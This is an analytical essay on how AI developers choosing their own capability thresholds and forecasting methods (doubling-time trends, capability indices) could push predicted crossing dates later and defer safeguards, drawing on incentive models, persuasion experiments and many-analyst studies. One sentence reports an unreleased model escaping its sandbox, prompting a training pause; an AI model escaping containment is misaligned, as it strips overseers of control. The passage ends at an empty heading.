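# Incentives for AI developers to choose forecasting methods that delay safeguards

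## How a forecast can trigger a safeguard

Companies that build advanced AI models have published policies that tie safeguards to what the models can do. A company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Some of these safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a positive test may have a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. To avoid this, the company can extrapolate from past progress to estimate when the ability will arrive, and start work early enough to be ready.

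The company that pays for a safeguard usually makes the forecast too, and it can choose among several reasonable methods. If one method gives a date for the ability that is a year later than another's, choosing it lets the company put off a year of costs. How much this choice matters depends first on how a forecast triggers a safeguard.

### If-then commitments

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls these promises "if-then commitments". If an AI model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until risk mitigations Y are in place. In the primer's worked example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer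 may then deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store the model's weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

The ability in the "if" half is a capability threshold: a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Of the twelve company policies covered in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine contain such thresholds. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

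People can agree on an if-then commitment without agreeing on when the danger will come, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects the commitment to require little beyond testing. This works as long as the developer can put the safeguard in place soon after a test shows that the threshold has been crossed, and often it can't. A safeguard's lead time is the time needed to put it in place once work on it starts. The primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 safeguard standard before it had models that required it. Some safeguards have unknown lead times. For example, the primer treats getting models to reliably refuse harmful requests, without refusing nearly everything, as an open research problem that may not be solved on any particular schedule.

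Other safeguards must be in place before a developer builds the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that METR does not present as its own recommendation. One of its example tiers covers models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks, and the developer must secure its model weights against most malicious attackers before it develops a model at that tier. A developer cannot observe the abilities of a model it has not trained, so it needs a forecast to follow such a rule, whether or not the rule mentions one.

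A developer can start safeguards early in two ways. It can leave a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Or it can adopt a forecast trigger, a rule that starts safeguards when a forecast puts the crossing within a set time. A forecast trigger requires an estimate of when the threshold will be crossed, a question that if-then commitments had let everyone avoid.

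### From a trend to a date

The simplest forecast assumes that some measure of capability, C, rises in a straight line:

C(t) = a + bt

Here a is the level today, b is the gain per year and t is the number of years from now. If the threshold is K, the trend reaches it at

t* = (K − a) / b

This t* gives the predicted crossing date. With a lead time L, work on the safeguard must start by t* − L.

A straight line suits the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organization Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit all of them together so that

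score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and no information about dates, yet the best models' estimated capability rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ECI rescales these units.

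Suppose a threshold sits 1.1 units above today's best model, about twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If progress continues at 0.55 units a year, a model will cross the threshold in two years. The ends of the slope's confidence interval give about 20 months and about 29 months, so uncertainty about the slope alone can move the date by more than nine months.

The other relevant measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays human experts to attempt its tasks and times them. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes a human, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes the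 difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the natural rate is the doubling time d, the time in which the horizon doubles along a fitted trend. A horizon that starts at H₀ reaches H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. Setting that equal to the threshold K and solving for t gives

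days to crossing = log₂(K / H₀) × d

This is the straight-line formula again, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). In a forecast they call naive, they extended their own trend three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

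### A running example

A hypothetical developer makes the following calculation in March 2026. The example is retrospective, but it uses a trend estimate that was available at the time.

The developer starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026 and whose 50% time horizon is about 12 hours. By March, METR had added the model to its published measurements and corrected a statistical mistake that affected them. The developer's threshold is 167 hours, roughly one working month, and its safeguard has a lead time of 180 days. The developer uses a doubling time of 131 days, which is METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023.

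| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 hours on 5 February 2026 |
| Threshold | 167 hours |
| Doublings needed | log₂(167/12) = 3.80 |
| Doubling time | 131 days (130.8 before rounding) |
| Time to crossing | 497 days |
| Predicted crossing date | 17 June 2027 |
| Lead time | 180 days |
| Latest start | 19 December 2026 |

The developer therefore has about nine months before it must begin work on the safeguard. If it instead waits until it observes the crossing, and the trend holds, it will begin on 17 June 2027 and finish on 14 December 2027, when the best models will have a horizon of about 430 hours. During that half year, it must either pause or run models beyond its own threshold without the required safeguard.

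A buffer could do the same job as the forecast. On this trend the horizon reaches 64 hours on 19 December 2026, so a rule to start work when the observed horizon reaches 64 hours would give exactly 180 days' warning. But this assumes a doubling time of 131 days. If it were 100 days, the same buffer would give 138 days' warning, six weeks too few. Setting the width of a buffer therefore involves a forecast, even if no date appears in the policy.

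METR added a notice to its page on 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On the example's trend, the horizon passes 16 hours at the end of March 2026, within weeks of the calculation. The current tasks therefore could not reliably show when a model reached the 64-hour buffer or the 167-hour threshold, so the developer would need harder tests or would have to rely on the forecast. From 16 to 167 hours, the forecast covers more than three doublings that these tasks cannot check.

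The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Each day added to the doubling time delays the predicted crossing date by 3.8 days, and published doubling times differ by months depending on the period they cover. Doubling the threshold delays the predicted date by 131 days.

### What existing documents ask for

True forecast triggers are hard to find in what developers have published. The clearest is in an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer. OpenAI promised to harden its security if its models reach "(or are forecasted to reach)" the level it called high risk, and to finish the work by the time they reached it. OpenAI was to make the forecast itself. The passages that METR excerpts from the framework's second version attach safeguards to systems that reach or cross a threshold, but they also require security controls during development,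 which again presupposes some idea of what the systems will be able to do.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires forecasts but does not tie safeguards to them. It applies to providers who choose to use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. These signatories must define tiers of risk for their models. For each such risk, Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other providers. Signatories must justify their estimates, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

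The measure doesn't specify a curve, a metric or a confidence level, so the signatory chooses the method. It also doesn't require any action based on the estimated date. Under the same measure, signatories must describe the mitigations they would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", wording that refers to an observed crossing. In the running example, a signatory could report June 2027 as its estimate, let 19 December 2026 pass without starting work, and still meet the clause on timelines. Its periodic review of the framework must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and a careful reviewer might catch the gap there.

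METR (2025) drafted wording for these estimates in the August 2025 version of its template. The developer fills in a probability of exceeding its current highest tier within some number of months, then 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, a justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. Outsiders may never see the completed version. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, but AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the public gets summaries. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has sections on risk tiers, mitigations and security but none on timelines. It describes the decision that a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and notes that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is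 a cautious way to classify present models, but it does not predict future ones.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft for companies still behind the leading developers, with blanks for the numbers. Its stricter measures take effect when a model actually reaches a threshold, so forecasts only help the company prepare. The company fits scaling laws, which relate a model's test scores to the computing power used to train it, and uses them "to forecast how much training compute our models would need to exceed these thresholds". Staff report periodic forecasts to the chief executive and discuss them with an outside auditor every three to six months.

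Once the draft's stricter measures apply, though, they include something very close to a forecast trigger. Before training its leading model further, the company must write a safety case that uses test results and scaling laws to argue that the next increase in compute will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary mitigations. A third party must approve the safety case, and development may go no further than the approved case allows. A company that can't produce a convincing forecast therefore has to build the safeguard or stop. The developer still fits the scaling laws, but the third party can reject them. The forecast is in units of compute, so the calendar date it implies depends on when the developer decides to use that compute.

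Under most other commitments, developers act on evidence about existing models, with or without a safety margin. Amazon's policy, as METR excerpts it, applies safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before its models reach specific critical levels, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, judged it an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Thresholds for automated AI research are a special case because a test for accelerating AI progress, like the one Anthropic applied in 2026, uses the trend itself as evidence that a threshold has been crossed.

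It is often unclear who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks against criteria modeled on other high-risk industries. It found the widest gap between typical and best practice in risk governance, where the median score was 20% and the best practice found among the companies scored 75%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) reported that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack clear decision authority and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The formulas above give no date without a number for the threshold K, so a developer that hasn't set one has to choose it along with the forecasting method.

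## What a developer gains and risks by predicting a later date

A developer that chooses its own threshold and its own forecasting method has the means to produce a late date. The worry that it will do so rests on four premises:

1. Safeguards are costly, so a developer gains by putting them off.
2. The developer chooses the forecasting method.
3. Defensible methods give different dates.
4. Outsiders cannot tell a method chosen for its date from a method chosen sincerely.

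If all four hold, developers will tend to publish later predictions of the crossing date than they would if they had nothing to gain from the answer. A forecast biased this way can still turn out too early if progress slows, so one wrong forecast proves little, and the argument is only about forecasts on average.

Under most existing commitments the developer chooses the method, and the running example suggests that methods disagree, because each extra day of doubling time moves the predicted date by 3.8 days. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings, and they point to the poor record of self-assessment in other industries. Similarly, readers of a published forecast see the method the company kept but not the methods it tried and dropped. The developer's motive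 to choose a method that gives a later date depends on whether it benefits from delay.

### What a later date puts off

Protecting model weights from thieves takes staff, equipment and slower ways of working. A company may also have to restrict who can use a model, which reduces sales, or pause training to install the safeguard while its rivals catch up.

Two developers delayed training for safety or security reasons in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In October, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind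 competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced what seems to be the same delay, which had by then reached at least six weeks. He called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as experimental.

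Restricting a release can also hurt a developer commercially. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In an earlier talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months just before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". Even promises to slow down may hurt business. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that such promises unsettled some of the two companies' customers.

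Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, and a company that wants credit for caution has a reason to stress what it gave up by being cautious. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date, but concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change in some way.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that delay does not hurt a developer. The prospectus had disclosed a delay five weeks earlier, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement because a major index was adding it.

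None of these pauses followed from a forecast, and in each case the company accepted the burden. The pauses are good evidence that safeguards are burdensome enough for a developer to care when they start, but not that anyone has moved a forecast date to avoid them.

### How far a developer would defer

A small model shows how the motive interacts with the penalties. Let d be how many months later than its honest best estimate a developer sets its predicted date, and let v be what the developer gains by deferring safeguards for one month. Most of v is the running costs and lost sales that the developer avoids for that month. Deferring a one-off purchase saves only the interest, so at 10% a year, putting off $240 million of security equipment by a month saves about $2 million.

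Against this the developer risks its credibility and perhaps legal liability. These costs plausibly grow faster than in proportion to the delay, since a forecast that is one month late looks like ordinary error and a forecast that is a year late invites questions. Suppose they come to c·d²/2. The net gain is then

G(d) = v·d − c·d²/2

An extra month costs about c·d, so the developer stops when c·d equals v:

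d* = v / c

With v = $20 million and c = $5 million, d* is 4 months. The developer gains $80 million from the deferral and expects to lose $40 million in penalties, for a net gain of $40 million.

In the running example, using a doubling time of about 163 days instead of 131 moves the predicted crossing date from 17 June to 17 October 2027, and the latest start date for the safeguard from 19 December 2026 to 19 April 2027. If the 131-day trend is right, a safeguard started on the later date will be ready four months after the crossing. Other people bear most of the risk during those months, and the developer takes that risk into account only to the extent that it could bring liability or damage the developer's reputation.

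The dollar figures are invented, and only their ratio affects the date. For scale, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so $20 million is less than half a percent of a month's revenue. Putting off a safeguard that cost 1% of revenue would save $56 million a month, and with the same c, the developer would defer by 11 months. But a company that size probably has more reputation to lose, and c is much harder to estimate than v.

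The model so far assumes that the penalty begins with the first month. This is doubtful, because it is hard to punish a developer for using a method that a competent, disinterested analyst could have chosen. Let D be the number of months between the developer's best estimate and the latest defensible date, and let the penalty start only beyond D, at c·(d − D)²/2. Up to D, each extra month brings in v and costs nothing, so the developer never stops short of D. Beyond D the earlier calculation applies, and

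d* = D + v / c

If D is six months, the developer defers work on the safeguard by ten months. In the running example, it would then start in October 2027, four months after the crossing.

A fixed penalty for any forecast beyond D, such as a fine, could hold the developer to exactly D if it exceeded $40 million, the most the developer can gain by going past D in this example. But neither kind of penalty would make the developer choose a date earlier than D. Doubling c cuts the overshoot from four months to two but doesn't change the first six months, whereas a rule that makes the latest defensible date one month earlier also makes the developer's date one month earlier.

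### Persuading an audience with a model

Penalties depend on how the audience interprets the forecast. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analyze people who persuade without revealing new facts. A persuader proposes a model for interpreting facts the audience already has, and the audience adopts it if it makes those facts look more likely than the audience's own model does.

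In the paper's main example, an entrepreneur has failed twice and then succeeded three times. An investor who thinks the entrepreneur's chance of success has been constant, and who began with no idea what it was, will put the chance for the next venture at 57%. A persuader who wants the investment proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three ventures count. This raises the estimate to 80%. The persuader's model also fits the record better, because the record has a probability of 8.3% under that model and 1.7% under the constant-chance model. The investor therefore seems to have good reason to switch, even if the constant-chance model is true. The investor's mistake is to ignore that the persuader chose where to put the change after seeing the results.

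More data doesn't necessarily help, because a longer record gives a persuader more places to claim that a change occurred. But the better a model fits the data and the audience's prior beliefs, the less a persuader can use it to change those beliefs.

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory in an experiment. Participants acting as advisers and investors saw ten years of successes and failures at a fictional company. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, but investors didn't know when. The adviser sent the investor an account that gave the year of the change and the chance of success under each executive. Some advisers earned more if the investor thought success was likely under the current executive, some if the investor thought it was unlikely, and some if the investor's estimate was accurate.

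Advisers slanted their claims towards their incentives and adjusted the rest of their account, including the year of the change, to fit the record. Investors choosing between an adviser's account and the true process chose the adviser's 49% of the time. Telling investors about the advisers' incentives did not bring the average investor closer to the truth, but advisers claimed less when a rival account fit the record well.

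The year of the change plays the same role as a breakpoint in a capability trend, the date at which an analyst splits the trend into an earlier and a later part. At present, though, a late date is harder to fit to the data. Task lengths have recently been doubling faster than before, so a trend that speeds up fits better than a single steady one and crosses the threshold earlier. Readers of a safety forecast are also often specialists, who can compare it with the trends that METR and Epoch AI publish. These checks probably restrain a developer that wants to argue for a slow curve, but they do little to limit its choice of threshold or confidence level, which also move the date and which past data can't show to be wrong.

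General suspicion isn't much of a remedy either. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, an audience that demands a better fit from persuaders with known biases becomes less responsive to all data and can still be misled. A regulator that discounts every company forecast will also discount an honest early warning.

### Late dates without bad faith

The advisers in the experiment knew what they were paid to do. A developer could act just as knowingly, with an executive asking for the latest date the company could defend. The incentive model describes this kind of deliberate choice.

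Motivated reasoning can also lead to a later predicted date, even when nobody intends to mislead. An analyst who wants more time may find the arguments for a coming slowdown slightly more convincing than she otherwise would, and still believe everything in her report. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that their framework could extend to people persuading themselves.

It can also happen through uneven checking, even if the analyst's judgment on each point is sound. Suppose each reasonable method gives a date that is equally likely to be three months too early or three months too late. The analyst accepts a late date because it matches what everyone hoped. An early date would be expensive, so she looks for errors, reworks the forecast with another reasonable method and accepts whatever comes out. If the second result is independent of the first, the final date is late three times out of four,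 and the average across all cases is a month and a half late. If she is willing to rework an early result up to three times, the final date is late 15 times out of 16, and the average rises to 2.6 months. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but checking a welcome one less carefully creates the bias.

Only the deliberate route requires bad faith, so a late forecast is poor evidence of dishonesty. Penalties also have limited effect because they deter someone who is weighing v against c, but not an analyst who stopped checking too soon and doesn't know she has anything to weigh. Committing to a forecasting method in advance would constrain analysts whether or not they act in bad faith.

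### Reasons to predict an early date

So far the model has left out everything a developer gains from an early date. Some of those gains are large.

The clearest risk of predicting a later date is raising less capital. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as basing its core business plan on AI that builds better AI, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who believe that this is close have a reason to pay more for the shares. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing. When its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the accompanying research agenda "also a positioning play", because it extended Anthropic's brand as the responsible developer. Early dates also get politicians' attention, though it isn't always favorable. In *We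 Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and "doomerism".

Staff also put pressure on developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them it mattered to them. Staff can also resign and criticize a developer publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported responses from other researchers and from lawmakers of both parties. A developer with many such employees would find it hard to keep quiet about a forecast that those employees thought was too convenient.

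Suppose that in the model each month of deferral also loses the developer capital, recruits and goodwill worth e. Its net gain per month is then v − e. If e is $15 million, the developer still gains $5 million a month by waiting, so it still predicts a date one month past the latest defensible one. If e is $25 million, it prefers the earliest defensible date. Within the defensible range, only the sign of v − e affects the choice, so moderately strong reasons to predict early don't produce a moderately early date.

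The risk of embarrassment does give the developer a reason to stop short of the latest date in the range. If models cross the threshold well before the predicted date, the developer looks careless or worse, even if its method was defensible. Suppose this risk adds a cost of k·d²/2 from the first month. With k = $4 million and no gain from early dates, the developer stops at five months, inside the six-month range. Outside measurement makes this cost more credible. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that had forecast steady progress would have had to explain the discrepancy. But this risk depends on someone being able to detect the crossing, and METR could not reliably do so with its current tasks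 at the running example's threshold.

Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that if its models outpace its safeguards, the company could face more safety incidents, new government restrictions and damage to its reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These risks all belong in c or k, and a company that takes them seriously will want its safeguards in place on time.

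It's unclear whether developers benefit more overall from predicting an earlier or a later date, and the answer probably differs between developers. Capital, recruits and attention depend on what a developer tells the public, while the savings depend on the forecast that determines when safeguards start. A developer could in principle get both by predicting an early date in public and using a later one to schedule its safeguards.

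### Early in public, late in the safeguard forecast

Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader facing different audiences does better with private, tailored messages than with one public message. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Clark, is the best public evidence on whether an AI developer could do this. It predicts an early date. The length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with seven months on an earlier trend, and the essay gives 2027 as the year in which AI could take on tasks that take a person weeks. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark consider whether progress follows an S-curve and is about to level off, but think this unlikely.

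Anthropic attaches caveats to most of these numbers. It calls the eightfold figure for lines of code almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the Mythos Preview model as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In one set of tests, a Claude judge compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with what the human researcher had done. The judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but rated models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time when the researcher's move was already strong. Anthropic published both figures, but a company could make the automation of AI research look close by citing only the first, or distant by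 citing only the second.

A company might say publicly that its engineers are merging far more code, then report in a formal safety assessment that progress has not accelerated enough to require anything new. It may be telling each audience what suits it, or the two statements may measure different things. Engineers can merge far more code while models improve at the old rate, because another step in the work then limits progress. Anthropic says that human code review has already become such a bottleneck. Its formal test for accelerating progress concerns the trend in model capabilities, so a finding there needn't contradict a claim about engineers' output.

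The prospectus is also mixed evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic presented its training delay as a risk to investors and as safety leadership to everyone else ("Same fact, two audiences"). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

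If a developer's public statement and its safeguard forecast concern the same measure and threshold, it can't attribute a discrepancy between them to different measures. In the running example, a four-month doubling time puts the crossing of 167 hours in mid-May 2027, and a seven-month doubling time puts it in late April 2028. A developer that cited four months in public and used seven in its safeguard forecast would have to explain a gap of more than eleven months. A developer that dismissed the S-curve in public and then relied on it to set the date would also have to explain the inconsistency. Comparing the two forecasts requires access to both, which the EU's AI Office has for signatories of the Code of Practice but the public usually doesn't.

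## How one set of data supports many results

Readers of published research and of developers' forecasts see only the method that the authors kept. Economists and psychologists have studied how much results change when the data stay the same and only the method differs.

To forecast a crossing date, an analyst must choose a curve, a metric, a period of past data, a set of models and a confidence level. A complete set of these choices is a specification. Specification searching means trying or considering several specifications and reporting one because of the result it gives.

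### Searching for a result

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described economists fitting "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and reporting the ones they found pleasing. He thought this search was often well intentioned. But the usual measures of statistical uncertainty don't account for it, because they assume that the economist chose the model before seeing the results.

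Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder, using data on 44 American states in 1950. With a regression that included every candidate variable, Leamer estimated that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then imagined five analysts who disagreed about which variables belonged in the model. For each analyst, he calculated the most extreme estimates possible from changing how the doubtful variables entered the model.

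| Analyst's starting belief | Estimated effect of one execution |
|---|---|
| Punishment matters, other causes are doubtful | 0.9 to 22.6 murders prevented |
| Criminals weigh expected gains and losses | 10.2 to 15.9 prevented |
| Only the chance of execution clearly matters | from 28.7 prevented to 1.9 caused |
| Poverty causes murder | from 25.6 prevented to 12.4 caused |
| Murder is a crime of passion | from 17.3 prevented to 4.1 caused |

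Leamer called an inference fragile if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it, and he judged this one too fragile to believe.

More data of the same kind reduces sampling uncertainty but not uncertainty about the statistical model, so it doesn't remove fragility. Leamer compares this to a roomful of volunteers measuring a coin with rulers. Three more roomfuls would halve the standard error, but someone who wants a better estimate would do better to buy a micrometer. Similarly, scores from more AI models narrow the confidence interval around a trend's slope but don't show whether the trend will keep its shape.

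*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) later measured how much searching through analyses can distort a result. It simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so a conventional test should wrongly detect an effect in 5% of them. The simulated researcher could choose among ordinary options and report whichever analysis detected an effect.

| What the researcher may choose | False-positive rate |
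|---|---|
| Either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after the first 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single option raises the rate above 13%, but the four together raise it to twelve times the nominal 5%.

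The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four options to study an effect that doesn't exist. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical blog post, describes the article as suggesting that most published results in psychology could be false. The simulation can't show that by itself, because the share of false results also depends on how hard researchers search and how many of the effects they study are real.

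Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Their first account, which was truthful but incomplete, described 20 students and two songs, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. The full experiment had 34 students, a third song and many other measures, and the experimenters checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the effect was smaller and far from significant (p = 0.33).

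Simmons and colleagues attribute such results to motivated reasoning about ambiguous choices, not to dishonesty. In about 30 articles they looked through, the cutoff for discarding a reaction time as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

### Bias from a single analysis

A developer might truthfully say that it ran only one forecast, but Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* why running one analysis doesn't rule out the problem. Let y be the data, φ the analyst's choices and T(y; φ) the result. In what they call fishing, the analyst computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. But an analyst can also let the data guide her choices and compute only T(y; φ(y)). She runs one analysis, but she would have run a different one if the data had been different.

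Their examples include two psychology papers from the same journal and year. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, and reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink when most fertile. Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, and reported that fertility affected the political views of single and married women in opposite ways. A pattern for pink alone would also have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy did not try many comparisons and pick the ones that worked. But each choice can seem like the only sensible one to a researcher who sees only one set of data.

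The same thing can happen in a forecast. Suppose an analyst decides how to treat the newest model's score after seeing it. If the score is low, she includes it as a sign that progress is slowing, and the predicted crossing date moves two months later. If the score is high, she excludes it as an outlier, and the date doesn't change. When high and low scores are equally likely, her forecasts are a month late on average. She never compares two dates, so an auditor who looked only for discarded forecasts would not detect the bias.

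### Honest analysts with the same data

How far a developer can move a forecast date by searching among methods depends on how much defensible methods disagree. Many-analyst studies measure this disagreement by giving independent teams the same data and question. The teams have little to gain from any particular answer, so their results show the range of answers available to someone who wants a particular one.

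In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams reported odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that darker-skinned players received more red cards. Their estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

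The teams disagreed less than the full range of estimates suggests. Fifteen of the 29 estimates fell between 1.21 and 1.39, and the highest was so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, nearly a third of the teams found no significant relationship.

It was hard to predict which teams would get which results. Estimates varied about as much among more expert teams as among less expert ones, and the team leaders' initial beliefs had no significant relationship with their teams' estimates. Specialists' confidence in a team's method was almost uncorrelated with the team's estimate (−0.03). If the same holds for capability forecasts, a reviewer can judge a developer's method sound and still not know whether the forecast date is unusually late.

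Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study in brain imaging. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

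In the largest of the three studies, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. To try to explain the spread in results, the organizers also coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work. These decisions explained less than 5% of the variance in the numerical results.

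Some of that spread may have come from an ambiguous question. The data included several measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies, from healthcare to housing. Engzell (*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, 2023) therefore argues that the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (*Reply to Engzell*, 2023) answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Kummerfeld and Jones (*One data set, many analysts*, 2023) also trace part of the variability in such studies to three pitfalls that analysts could learn to avoid.

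Engzell's objection also applies to safety forecasts. Until someone fixes a metric and a threshold, the question "When will models become dangerous?" leaves a developer at least as much latitude as the immigration question did. Once these are fixed, a simple forecast should be much easier to explain than the survey results. The date in the running example depends on a starting horizon, a threshold and a doubling time, so a reader who has these numbers for two forecasts can trace any difference between the dates to them. Differences between forecasts based on expert judgment or elaborate simulations are harder to trace.

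### What choosing the latest date gains

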